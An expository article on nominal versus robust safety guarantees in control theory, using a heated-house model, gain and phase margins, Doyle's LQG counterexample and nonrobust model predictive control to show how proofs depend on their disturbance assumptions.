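# Nominal and Robust Safety Guarantees: Control Theory, Verified Neural Network Controllers and AI Safety Cases

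## What a safety guarantee is conditional on

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with making a physical system behave in a prescribed way, usually by measuring and adjusting it automatically. Control engineers also prove that the systems they build will behave in certain ways, for example that an aircraft will level out after a gust or that a chemical reactor will never exceed a certain temperature. Every such proof concerns a mathematical model and holds under stated conditions. A *nominal* guarantee holds when the system and its surroundings behave exactly as modelled, while a *robust* guarantee holds for every departure from the model within a stated set. Engineers made the study of robust guarantees a formal discipline in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the IEEE overview *Robust stability*. The distinction now applies to neural networks that act as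 controllers, and possibly to the written safety arguments that AI developers produce for their systems.

### A heated house

The textbook chapter *Analysis of Linear Control Systems* opens with the example of home heating. The *plant* is the physical system under control, here the house and its heating equipment. A thermometer measures the temperature, and the *controller*, which sits in the thermostat, compares the reading with the desired temperature and adjusts the heating. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because the controller acts on measurements of the plant.

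A *model* is a set of equations that stands in for the plant, and its *state* is the list of numbers needed at a given moment to predict what it will do next. A *disturbance* is any departure from the model. In a heated building, the wind or outside temperature may change, or someone may disconnect a radiator. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois include two more examples, doors opening and visitors adding warmth. Many textbooks use "disturbance" only for influences like the weather and call the missing radiator "plant variation" or "model uncertainty". Here "disturbance" covers both, because either can make a guarantee fail.

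Let x be the difference between the actual and the desired temperature, in tens of degrees, so that 0.1 means one degree. Let time advance in steps of an hour, and let x⁺ be the state one step later. The usual notation, which Mayne (2015) sets out, is x⁺ = f(x, u) for a system with control input u and no disturbance, and x⁺ = f(x, u, w) for the same system with a disturbance w. A very simple house would be

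x⁺ = x + u + w,

in which the temperature stays where it is unless the heating or a disturbance changes it. A controller that corrects half of the difference every hour applies u = −0.5x. Substituting this into the model gives the closed loop

x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

If w were always zero, the controller would not need the thermometer. For a house that starts at x = 1, an engineer could work out the inputs in advance (−0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on) and get the same result. But if w is 0.1 every hour, it adds 0.1 to the error at each step under the prepared schedule, and the error grows without limit, whereas the controller that measures x keeps it bounded. *Analysis of Linear Control Systems* explains more generally that a controller without measurements cannot compensate for what it has no information about. Feedback exists because of disturbances, so it is a little odd to prove things about a feedback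 loop by assuming there are none. There are good reasons to do so, mainly that the proofs are easier, but the assumption should be treated with care.

### Stability, safety and performance

Engineers prove several kinds of property, and a proof of one may establish nothing about another.

*Stability* concerns an equilibrium, a state in which the undisturbed system would remain forever. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. Formally, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium remains within ε of it for all time. The equilibrium is *asymptotically* stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it. Engineers also use "stability" to mean that "bounded disturbances give bounded errors", as FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, puts it. A linear loop, such as the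 heated house, that converges when undisturbed also has bounded errors under bounded disturbances, but a nonlinear system that converges when undisturbed may not.

*Safety* means that a system's state never leaves a *safe set* of permitted states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 distinguished two properties of programs: safety, which requires that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which requires that good things eventually do. The paper classes asymptotic stability with liveness and argues that control theory has given safety much less attention. It formally defines safety as *forward invariance* of the safe set, which means that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A single measurement outside the set is enough to refute a claim of safety, but no finite record can refute a claim that the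 state will eventually converge.

*Performance* is how well the system does its job. *Analysis of Linear Control Systems* measures it by the mean square of the tracking error, which is the difference between the desired and actual values. The designer's goal there is to minimize this mean square without requiring more heat than the heating can deliver.

Changing the controller in the undisturbed house shows that it can have some of these properties without the others. With no control at all, u = 0, the house keeps whatever temperature it has, so it is safe for any band |x| ≤ r but never approaches the target. With u = −1.5x, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = −0.5x, which is asymptotically stable, but a house that starts ten degrees too cold is five degrees too warm an hour later. This is unsafe if everything above x = 0.3 is forbidden. With u = −0.1x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x, which is stable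 and safe for every band around zero but performs poorly, taking about seven hours to halve an error that the original controller halves in one.

### The general form of a guarantee

All the guarantees that follow have one shape. Fix a model of the closed loop, a set X₀ of starting states, a set W of disturbances and a property P. The guarantee is then:

for every starting state x₀ in X₀, and every sequence of disturbances w₀, w₁, w₂, … drawn from W, the resulting trajectory has property P.

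A guarantee is nominal when the disturbance set W contains only zero. It can still cover many starting states, so the engineer need not know the starting state exactly. A guarantee for W also holds for every subset of W, so a robust guarantee includes the nominal one whenever W contains zero. Extending a guarantee to a larger disturbance set requires further argument.

*Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part I)* (2018) defines nominal and robust forward invariance separately for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. A set is robustly forward invariant when every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, whatever value the disturbance takes. When the system has no disturbance, this definition reduces to nominal forward invariance. The paper also defines a weaker property, which requires only that from each starting state *some* pairing of trajectory and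 disturbance stays in the set. A set can have this weaker property even if other disturbances would drive the system out of it. The sequel, *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020), describes invariance that is uniform in the disturbances as key to certifying safety in real applications.

For the heated house, x⁺ = 0.5x without disturbance, so the state halves at each step and goes to zero. Every band |x| ≤ r is nominally safe, since halving a number in the band keeps it in the band.

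If w stays at 0.1, a steady gain of one degree an hour, the state settles where x = 0.5x + 0.1, so x = 0.2. Starting from the target, x moves through 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875 as it approaches 0.2. The loop is still stable in the sense that its errors stay bounded, but it settles two degrees from the target.

A permitted band of |x| ≤ 0.15 is nominally safe but not safe against the disturbance set |w| ≤ 0.1, because from x = 0.15 the next state can be 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.175. The sequence above leaves the band at the third step even though it starts at zero. The wider band |x| ≤ 0.25 is safe against the same disturbances. From any state in it, the next state is at most 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.225 in size, which is still inside the band, so the same bound applies at every later step.

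If |x| ≤ r and |w| ≤ d, the largest possible magnitude of the next state is 0.5r + d, which is within r exactly when d ≤ 0.5r. The band of 0.15 therefore tolerates disturbances up to 0.075, which engineers would call its *margin*, and the band of 0.25 tolerates disturbances up to 0.125. By the same rule, the narrowest band that is safe against |w| ≤ 0.1 is 0.2. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) describes this smallest set, for systems of any dimension, as the set of states that a bounded disturbance can reach from the origin. In this example, no trajectory from zero goes beyond 0.2, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 brings the state arbitrarily close to 0.2.

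A nominal proof cannot rank controllers by how they behave under disturbance. The sluggish controller u = −0.1x also makes every band around zero nominally safe, so its nominal safety claim is identical to the original controller's. Under a steady disturbance w = 0.1, however, its closed loop x⁺ = 0.9x + w settles at x = 1, ten degrees from the target, while the original controller settles two degrees away.

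### Where disturbances come from

So far, w has stood for something like the weather. It can also stand for many other things, as the following table shows for the house.

| Source of disturbance | Example in the house | Resulting w in x⁺ = 0.5x + w |
|---|---|---|
| Outside force | Wind cools the house by one degree an hour | −0.1 |
| Wrong parameter | The heating delivers 80% of the correction that the model assumes | 0.1x |
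| Missing dynamics | Half of each correction arrives an hour late | 0.25 × (present x − previous x) |
| Sensor error | The thermometer reads too high by e | −0.5e |
| Actuator error | The heating delivers d more than the controller commands | d |
| Computation error | The thermostat rounds its command to the nearest 0.1 | at most 0.05 in size |

Sensor error enters at half its size because the controller multiplies the reading by 0.5. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) also treat error in the state estimate as actuation error, for a broad class of nonlinear systems, because a controller that works from a wrong estimate issues a wrong command. They then require a controller that keeps the original safe set safe under small errors and an enlarged set safe under larger ones. In the house, the band of 0.15 likewise holds up to |w| = 0.075, and a wider band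 holds beyond that.

The effect of a wrong parameter, unlike that of wind, depends on the state. The bound |w| ≤ 0.1 covers an error of 0.1x only while |x| ≤ 1. This holds inside the band |x| ≤ 0.25, where the error is at most 0.025, but the robust guarantee would not apply to a house that started at x = 3, where the error is 0.3.

Many designers with a sound proof have been surprised by dynamics that their model left out. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese remark that models of the plant are almost never perfect, and give the example of a beam turned by a motor. Their nominal model treats the beam as rigid. On that model their controller is stable, follows commands well and rejects disturbances. When they add the beam's flexing to the model, the closed loop with the same controller is unstable. The nominal proof was correct, but it applied only to a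 rigid beam. They then keep the rigid model, treat the flexing as an unknown within a stated bound, and find a controller that is stable for every plant within the bound. This controller responds about a thousand times more slowly than the original.

Disturbances can also occur together, and a guarantee against each one separately does not cover both at once. The band of 0.25 tolerates any |w| up to 0.125. Suppose the weather can shift the state by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the thermometer can be wrong by one degree, which contributes up to 0.05. Each is tolerable alone. But at x = 0.25, a reading of 0.15 leads to a correction of only 0.075, and if the weather adds 0.1, the next state is 0.275, which is outside the band.

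If the rounding thermostat replaces the faulty thermometer, it also contributes an error of at most 0.05, so the bounds again give 0.275. But the state never reaches 0.275. At x = 0.25 the thermostat rounds a correction of 0.125 to 0.1, the weather adds 0.1, and the state stays at 0.25. A check of the other states in the band finds none that leaves it. The bound of 0.05 allows rounding errors that this thermostat cannot make at the states where they would do harm. Dahleh and colleagues call such methods conservative to the extent that the disturbance set contains plants that could not occur. A robust proof may therefore fail because the system is unsafe, or only because the set was too large.

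### Formal verification and safety cases

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof, usually with the help of a computer program, to establish that a mathematically described system has a precisely stated property. The proof covers only the mathematical description. For example, a program can correctly prove that x⁺ = 0.5x never leaves |x| ≤ 0.15, but the real house can still leave that band when the weather changes.

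A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, takes this definition from a British defence standard. The evidence may include formal proofs, test results and expert judgement. The phrase "in a given environment" is the definition's closest equivalent to a disturbance set.

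## Nominal and robust stability in linear control

A system is *linear* if its response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of its responses to each. For linear systems, engineers can often calculate exactly how much error a nominal proof will tolerate. The heated house is linear. Suppose its heating delivers k times the correction that the controller commands, where the model assumes k = 1. With the original controller, u = −0.5x, the closed loop becomes

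x⁺ = x − 0.5kx = (1 − 0.5k)x.

The state shrinks at every step as long as 1 − 0.5k lies between −1 and 1, which holds for any k between 0 and 4. The controller u = −1.5x corrects three times as much, so it is stable only for k below 4/3. Both controllers are nominally stable, but the second fails when the heating is a third stronger than expected, whereas the first still works at almost four times the expected strength.

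### Gain and phase margins

The *gain margin* of a loop is the range of k over which the loop stays stable. Engineers often quote it in decibels (dB), where a doubling is about 6 dB.

The *phase margin* is the largest extra phase shift that a feedback loop can undergo, with its gain unchanged, before it becomes unstable. If a sine wave enters a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, but its size and timing can differ. The ratio of output size to input size is the system's *gain* at that frequency, and the shift in timing is its *phase*, measured as an angle with 360° for a full cycle.

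Timing matters because a controller works by opposing the error. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error, and if it is also as large as the error, the oscillation sustains itself. Let G and K be the *transfer functions* of the plant and the controller. At each frequency, a transfer function gives a complex number whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase. The product L = GK describes one trip around the loop, and an oscillation sustains itself at any frequency where L = −1.

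As the frequency varies, L traces a curve in the complex plane, the *Nyquist plot*. A stable loop whose gain or phase changes gradually stays stable until the curve touches −1. A change in gain stretches or shrinks the curve, and a change in phase rotates it about the origin. The two margins measure how much stretching and how much rotation it takes to reach −1. Scherer's lecture notes, *Theory of Robust Control*, calculate them for a model of a flexible satellite. The loop tolerates up to 1.85 times its nominal gain, a phase shift of about 32°, or a delay of up to 0.98 seconds.

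Each of these numbers holds only if nothing else changes. In the house, a correction that arrives an hour late gives x⁺ = x − 0.5k × (previous x), which is stable only for k below 2. The original controller therefore tolerates either heating that is three times too strong or an hour's delay, but not both. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) warns that a small combined change in gain and phase can destabilise a loop even if both margins are large. In plants with several inputs, testing one channel at a time likewise misses the effect of simultaneous changes across channels.

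A better measure for combined changes in gain and phase is the shortest distance from the Nyquist plot to −1, which is the smallest value of |1 + L| over all frequencies. Scherer gives an example in which the plot passes close to −1 even though the gain and phase margins are both much larger than that distance.

### The four properties and their tests

Stability and performance can each be nominal or robust, which gives four properties. Their tests use two functions of L:

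S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S is the *sensitivity*. If the desired output is a sine wave of size 1, the tracking error is a sine wave of size |S|, so |S| = 0.1 means an error of 10%. T is the *complementary sensitivity*, which gives the actual output for the same desired output. S and T add up to 1, so they cannot both be close to zero at the same frequency.

**Nominal stability** means that the loop is stable when the plant equals the model. It requires every signal in the loop to stay bounded, not only the output. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, a set of online course notes, gives an example in which an unstable factor in the controller cancels against the plant. S and T are both stable, but the command the controller sends to the plant grows exponentially.

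**Nominal performance** means that the tracking error stays within a specified limit when the plant equals the model. The designer writes the limit at each frequency as 1/|Wₚ|, where the weight Wₚ is large at frequencies where tracking must be accurate. The test is

|WₚS| < 1 at every frequency.

**Robust stability** means that the loop is stable for every plant in a stated set. A common choice is the set of plants G(1 + WΔ), where Δ is any stable system whose gain is at most 1. The weight W (no longer the disturbance set, for which the previous section used the same letter) gives the size of the model error. If |W| = 0.2 at some frequency, the plant's response there may differ from the model's by up to 20%, in any phase. W is usually small at low frequencies and large at high ones, though choosing its size is a problem in itself. Scherer's definition also requires the plant to have as many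 unstable modes as the model, so the guarantee does not cover an unstable mode that the modeller missed. The test is

|WT| < 1 at every frequency.

This test follows from the *small gain theorem*: if two stable systems are connected in a loop, so that each one's output is the other's input, the loop is stable when the product of their gains is below 1 at every frequency. Intuitively, a signal travelling around such a loop shrinks on each pass and dies out.

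To apply the theorem, separate the unknown Δ from everything else. Let v be the command that the controller sends to the plant, and let p be the extra input that represents the model error. Then p = ΔWv, and the plant's output is G(v + p). If the desired output is zero, the controller responds with

v = −KG(v + p) = −L(v + p), and therefore v = −Tp.

So Δ takes Wv = −WTp as input and outputs p, forming a loop of two systems, Δ and −WT. Δ is stable by assumption, and −WT is stable because the nominal loop is stable. Since the gain of Δ is at most 1, the theorem guarantees stability whenever |WT| is below 1 at every frequency.

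The converse also holds. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some permitted Δ has the size and phase to send the signal back unchanged, so the oscillation never dies out. The test therefore fails only when the set contains a plant that the controller cannot stabilise. In the beam example from Dahleh and colleagues, where flexing destabilised a controller designed for a rigid beam, the test fails between about 3 and 70 radians per second.

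An exact test for a set can still be conservative for a particular plant. In the house example, |T| is largest for very slow changes, where it equals 1. The test therefore allows model errors of just under 100%, or k between 0 and 2, although the loop tolerates k up to 4. The limit is 100% because the set treats errors in both directions alike, so an error of that size includes heating that delivers nothing.

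Simulation is a poor substitute for the test. Scherer simulated the satellite with sample plants from a set in which the model error approaches 80% at high frequencies, and the samples suggested that the loop was robustly stable. But |WT| peaks at about 1.09, so the set contains at least one destabilizing plant that the samples missed.

**Robust performance** means that the tracking error stays within its limit for every plant in the set. For a plant with model error Δ, the loop function is L + WΔL, so the requirement is

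|Wₚ| < |1 + L + WΔL| for every permitted Δ.

The worst Δ makes WΔL point directly against 1 + L, which reduces the right-hand side to |1 + L| − |WL|. Moving |WL| to the left and dividing by |1 + L| gives the test:

|WₚS| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency.

This test is stricter than the tests for nominal performance and robust stability combined. Suppose that at some frequency the specification allows a tracking error of 10%, so Wₚ = 10, and the nominal error is 6%, with S = 0.06 and T = 0.94. Suppose also that the plant's response may differ from the model by up to 64%, so W = 0.64. Then |WₚS| and |WT| are both about 0.6, so the loop passes both separate tests, but their sum is 1.2, which is above 1. The worst plant in the set has only 36% of the modelled gain, which reduces L from 15.7 to about 5.7. The loop is still stable, but its tracking error rises to 15%, which exceeds the 10% allowed.

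This failure requires the two values to occur at the same frequency, which can happen in a complete design. For example, Scherer's satellite design, with a model error that approaches 70% at high frequencies, passes the tests for nominal performance and robust stability but fails the test for robust performance.

Designers often replace the sum with the square root of |WₚS|² + |WT|², because standard software can minimise its peak. They require the square root to stay below 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* presents this condition as equivalent to the sum test, but Scherer correctly describes it as only sufficient. If |WₚS| is 0.9 and |WT| is 0.05, they pass the sum test, but the square root is about 0.90, which is above the limit.

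### Optimal control with full measurement

In *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Safonov and Fan (1997) recount how control theory came to neglect stability margins. From about 1959, academic theorists developed methods whose controllers were provably stable, and even optimal, if the plant model was accurate enough. By 1975, their mathematical formulations still did not include the stability margin.

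The best known of these methods is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR). The designer chooses weights for the squares of the states and inputs, and the method finds the controller that minimises the weighted total over time. LQR assumes that the model is exact and that sensors measure every state, and its formulation does not include a set of disturbances.

Even so, the solution is robust. For a single input in continuous time, the optimal loop satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so its Nyquist plot never enters the disc of radius 1 around −1. This disc covers the real axis between −2 and 0, so the plot can cross the negative real axis only at −2 or further out, and the gain must fall by at least half to bring a crossing to −1. The disc also covers every point of the unit circle within 60° of −1, so rotating the plot by less than 60° cannot bring it to −1.

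LQR therefore has guaranteed margins of 60° of phase and 6 dB of gain reduction, with no upper limit on gain. Safonov and Fan credit the gain result to P. K. Wong in 1975 and the phase result to Safonov and Michael Athans in 1976, both for several inputs that change at once. Flight-control engineers still use these results. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses the same inequality to guarantee the input margins at every flight condition a design covers.

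The guarantee does not carry over fully to digital controllers, which act at discrete moments. Postlethwaite (2000), in an email about LQR, explains that the margins of discrete-time designs approach the continuous-time margins as the sampling rate increases. At a fixed rate there may be almost no margin. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time example with full measurement in which the tolerable increase in gain shrinks to zero as the penalty on control approaches zero.

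### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors rarely measure every state, so controllers usually rely on an *estimator*, which simulates the plant as it runs and corrects the simulated state whenever the predicted measurement differs from the real one. The *Kalman filter* is the estimator with the smallest mean square error when the plant and the sensors are subject to random noise of known intensity. An LQR controller that acts on a Kalman filter's estimates is a *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller.

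An LQG controller is optimal, on average, for a plant with random forces and sensor noise, so its design accounts for these disturbances. But it assumes that the equations of the plant are correct, and early applications went badly. Safonov and Fan describe a design study for a Trident submarine in which an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results.

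In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, settled whether LQG controllers have any guaranteed margins. As MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, point out, the entire abstract of his paper reads "There are none". His proof is a plant with two states, one input and one measurement:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

A dot denotes a rate of change. The random force w has intensity σ and acts equally on both states, while the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Without control, deviations grow exponentially. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalises deviations more heavily relative to control effort.

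The optimal controller applies u = −f × (the sum of the two estimated states), and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in the predicted measurement, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the command, while the filter's model still assumes m = 1. The closed loop has four states, two real and two estimated. It is stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive, and the constant coefficient gives the condition

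1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

For q = σ = 1, both f and d are about 4.24, so df is about 17.9. The condition fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/17.9, or about 1.056, so a gain about 5.6% above nominal destabilises the loop. At m = 1.1, deviations double about every 7.6 units of time. This sensitivity is not visible in the nominal loop, where deviations die out quickly because the polynomial has double roots at −0.62 and −1.62. If sensors measured both states, the LQR controller with the same q would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.47.

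The robust stability test gives the same answer. In this loop, |T| is largest at zero frequency, where it equals df, so |WT| stays below 1 only if the model error at that frequency is below 1/df, or 5.6%.

The estimator causes this problem because its model of the plant receives the same commands as the plant itself. If m = 1, each command moves the plant and the model equally, so the estimation error does not depend on the commands. If m differs from 1, every command also creates an estimation error, which then affects later commands. Large values of f and d amplify this feedback. With q = σ = 100 the tolerable increase in gain is 0.67%, and with q = σ = 10,000 it is about 0.01%. The tolerable increase never reaches zero, because a stable linear loop always tolerates a small enough gain error, whereas some stable nonlinear systems tolerate no disturbance.

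In Doyle's example, penalizing deviations more heavily or assuming larger forces makes the design more fragile. He noted that engineers had often treated both as ways of improving a design.

### Recovering the margins

The counterexample shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins, but a particular one may still have good margins. Doyle concluded that designers must check the margins of each design, as users of older methods already did. He also suggested that adding fictitious noise when calculating the filter might improve a design.

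In a recent letter to Doyle, the control engineer Sigurd Skogestad recomputed the margins of the 1978 example and tried this remedy. He compared Doyle's noise, which acts equally on both states, with noise that enters only where the control input does. All the optimal controllers below use q = 1.

| Design | Lowest tolerable gain | Highest tolerable gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR with both states measured | 0.471 | no limit | 61.8° |
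| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 10¹² | 0.904 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 1 | 0.908 | 1.08 | 9.2° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.517 | 6.05 | 51.1° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.474 | 167 | 61.4° |
| Simple PID controller | 0.333 | no limit | 46.1° |

An LQG controller designed for very large noise at the input recovers nearly all of the LQR margins. A wrong actuator gain acts like an extra force at the input, and the filter is designed to correct its estimates for large forces there. Doyle's noise always acts on both states at once, which a gain error does not do, so increasing the noise does not help. Skogestad found it even more "shocking" that no choice of q and σ gives Doyle's design an acceptable margin. As q and σ approach zero, df approaches 16, and the tolerable increase in gain approaches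 only 6.25%.

The last row of the table is for a PID controller, which bases its command on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Skogestad tuned it with a simple rule that he already recommended for plants of this type, and it had much better margins than Doyle's optimal design.

Adding fictitious noise in this way is one of a family of methods called *loop transfer recovery*. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces these methods to 1980s research that followed the counterexample, and develops them further. A filter designed for fictitious noise, however, is no longer optimal for the real noise. Even large gain and phase margins do not protect against every timing error. In Skogestad's figures, LQR with q = 10⁶ has a phase margin of 69.9°, but the loop responds so fast that a delay of 0.0016 time units destabilises it, compared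 with 0.27 for q = 1.

Skogestad mainly asked why engineers now rarely mention the problem. By his account, LQG is used almost everywhere as part of *model predictive control*, which repeatedly recomputes an optimal plan from the latest state estimate. He wondered whether the problem had "disappeared" because sensible weights seldom lead to poor margins. He also pointed out that most stability proofs for model predictive control assume perfect measurement of every state. When reviewers ask him for such a proof for his own simpler controllers, he cites Doyle's example, since an estimator can remove the robustness that the proof seems to guarantee.

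LQG controllers can still have small stability margins. MacMillan and McCuller computed LQG controllers for aligning the mirrors in LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, and all of them had phase margins below 10°, where engineers usually want at least 30°. Such small margins would be unacceptable in LIGO because its operating conditions drift. The researchers therefore added a limit on the peak of |T| to the optimisation. This limit guarantees a minimum phase margin, which is 30° if |T| never exceeds 1.93. The resulting controllers are optimal among those that respect the limit.

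Skogestad also asked for an example in which the plant is stable without control, since Doyle had stated that such examples were easy to construct. Lee and colleagues give a similar example in discrete time, with a plant that is stable by itself. As the sensor noise and the penalty on control approach zero together, the cost of a small error in the model grows without limit. They measure fragility by this cost rather than by a gain margin, so their example does not fully answer the question. They also show that fragility increases the amount of data a controller needs if it learns its model from data. In their version of Doyle's plant, the expected excess cost of such a controller is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5), where N is the number of recorded trajectories and σ now stands for both the sensor noise and the penalty on control. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the controller needs about 1,000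 times as much data for the same excess cost.

Recent work on controllers with constraints follows Doyle's advice to check each design. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) finds the optimal linear controller that keeps the state within given limits. This constraint changes the optimisation problem, so the standard LQR margins do not carry over, and the paper constructs a separate controller with certified margins. *Output Feedback Control of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Operational Constraints* (2026) studies a controller that switches on extra corrections near its limits, and shows how to calculate the gain and phase margins for every combination of active corrections.

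## Stability proofs that tolerate no disturbance, and input-to-state stability

The loop in Doyle's counterexample tolerates only a tiny error in its model, but a stable nonlinear loop may tolerate none. Even if its stability proof is correct, arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state away from the target. Researchers have found such loops in model predictive control, a method common in the chemical industry.

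### How a Lyapunov function proves stability

A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, so anyone can predict where it will end up without calculating its path. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this argument into a general method in 1892. Take a closed loop x⁺ = f(x) with its target at x = 0. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to every state and satisfies two conditions, which Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, writes as

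α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|)

V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − α₃(|x|).

Here |x| is the distance from the target, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ are continuous functions that start at zero and increase without limit. The first condition means that V is small when the state is near the target and large when it is far away. The second means that V falls at every step, and by more when the state is further away.

Asymptotic stability follows. A state that starts near the target has a small V, and it stays near because V never rises. V also cannot fall below zero, so its decreases must shrink to zero, and the distance from the target must shrink with them. For the heated house, where x⁺ = 0.5x, V = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

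The two conditions force V to be continuous at the target, but V can jump anywhere else. The proof remains valid if it does.

### Model predictive control

At every step, a *model predictive controller* (MPC) measures the state and uses a model to find the sequence of inputs with the lowest total penalty over the next N steps, where N is the *horizon*. It applies only the first input, then plans again from the next measurement. Each step in the plan adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the target, and the final state adds a further penalty. The optimisation can also include limits, such as the range of a valve.

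A plan that covers only N steps could leave the plant in a bad position at step N + 1, so designers usually add a *terminal constraint*, which requires the plan to end in a small region around the target. They also need a simple controller that, from any state in this region, keeps the state in the region and reduces the final penalty by at least the penalty for the step it takes.

Rawlings shows that the cost of the best plan is then a Lyapunov function. Suppose the controller has applied the first input of its plan, and the plant has moved exactly as the model predicted. The remaining N − 1 inputs still lead into the terminal region, and adding one input from the simple controller gives a complete new plan. Its cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the penalty for the step just taken. The new optimal plan has a cost no higher than this, so the optimal cost falls at every step.

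This argument holds only if the plant moves exactly as predicted. After a disturbance, the rest of the old plan starts from a different state and may no longer satisfy the constraints.

### A controller with no robustness

Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, gave examples of provably stable predictive controllers that arbitrarily small disturbances can destabilize. Their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to designs with state constraints and designs that combine a terminal constraint with a short horizon.

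Andrew Teel, one of the four researchers, analysed an example of the second kind that is simple enough to work by hand. The plant has two states and one input u between −1 and 1:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u)

x₂⁺ = |x|u,

where |x| is the distance of (x₁, x₂) from the origin. The controller plans two steps ahead, and the plan must end exactly at the origin.

If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that works is to apply u = 1, which moves the state to (0, |x|), and then u = 0, which moves it to the origin. If x₁ is already zero, the controller can apply u = 0 and reach the origin in one step. The control law is therefore u = 1 when x₁ ≠ 0 and u = 0 when x₁ = 0. From (1, 1), the state goes to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0). It reaches the origin within two steps from every other starting point too.

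Now suppose the sensor for x₁ has a small constant error and reads 0.000001 when x₁ is zero. At (0, 1.41) the controller receives a nonzero reading and applies u = 1, which keeps the state at (0, 1.41) forever. A smaller error would have the same effect. A small force that adds δ to both x₁ and x₂ at each step is worse, because x₁ is never zero and x₂ grows without limit, by at least δ per step.

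The failure comes from a discontinuity in the Lyapunov function. If the penalty for each step is |x|², the optimal cost is V = 2|x|² when x₁ ≠ 0, because the plan visits two states at that distance, and V = |x|² when x₁ = 0. This V satisfies both of Lyapunov's conditions, but it jumps by a factor of two at the line x₁ = 0. At (1, 1) it equals 4, and one undisturbed step reduces it to 2. If a disturbance leaves x₁ slightly above zero, V is about 4 again, so a disturbance, however small, can undo all the progress of the previous step.

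The plant is easy to control. A constant input of u = 0.5 multiplies the distance from the origin by at most 0.71 at each step. If a disturbance also moves the state by up to δ per step, the state still ends up within about 3.4δ of the origin. The fragility comes from the controller, which drives the state onto a line and then relies on the state being exactly on that line.

### Continuity as a repair

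If V is continuous, a small disturbance changes its value only slightly. At any distance from the target, an undisturbed step reduces V by a definite amount, so a small enough disturbance cannot cancel the reduction. V keeps falling until the state is close to the target, where the reductions become as small as the effect of the disturbance.

Grimm and colleagues proved that a predictive controller has some robustness if either its optimal cost or its control law is continuous. Their conference paper adds that a complete lack of robustness does not arise for linear plants with convex constraints. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* describes ways to rewrite some problems with state constraints to guarantee robust stability.

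Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study the plant

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u

x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³,

which no continuous control law can stabilise. When both states are positive, u must be negative, and when both are negative, u must be positive. A continuous law would have to pass through u = 0 somewhere in between, and the plant would stop there.

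Their controller plans three moves that must end at the origin. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1/9, three moves of −1/3 suffice. Their objective value is about 0.90, excluding the penalty on the starting state, which is the same for every plan. If x₂ is even slightly lower, every plan needs at least one move in the opposite direction, and the objective value jumps to at least 2.7. Such jumps occur along the whole curve x₂ = x₁³/9 except at the origin.

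The loop is still robust. After the first of three planned moves, the plant is in a state from which two moves are enough, and no such state lies on the curve. The gap between these states and the curve widens with distance from the origin, so a small disturbance cannot push the state across the curve when the state is far from the origin. It can when the state is close to the origin, but the jump in cost is small there.

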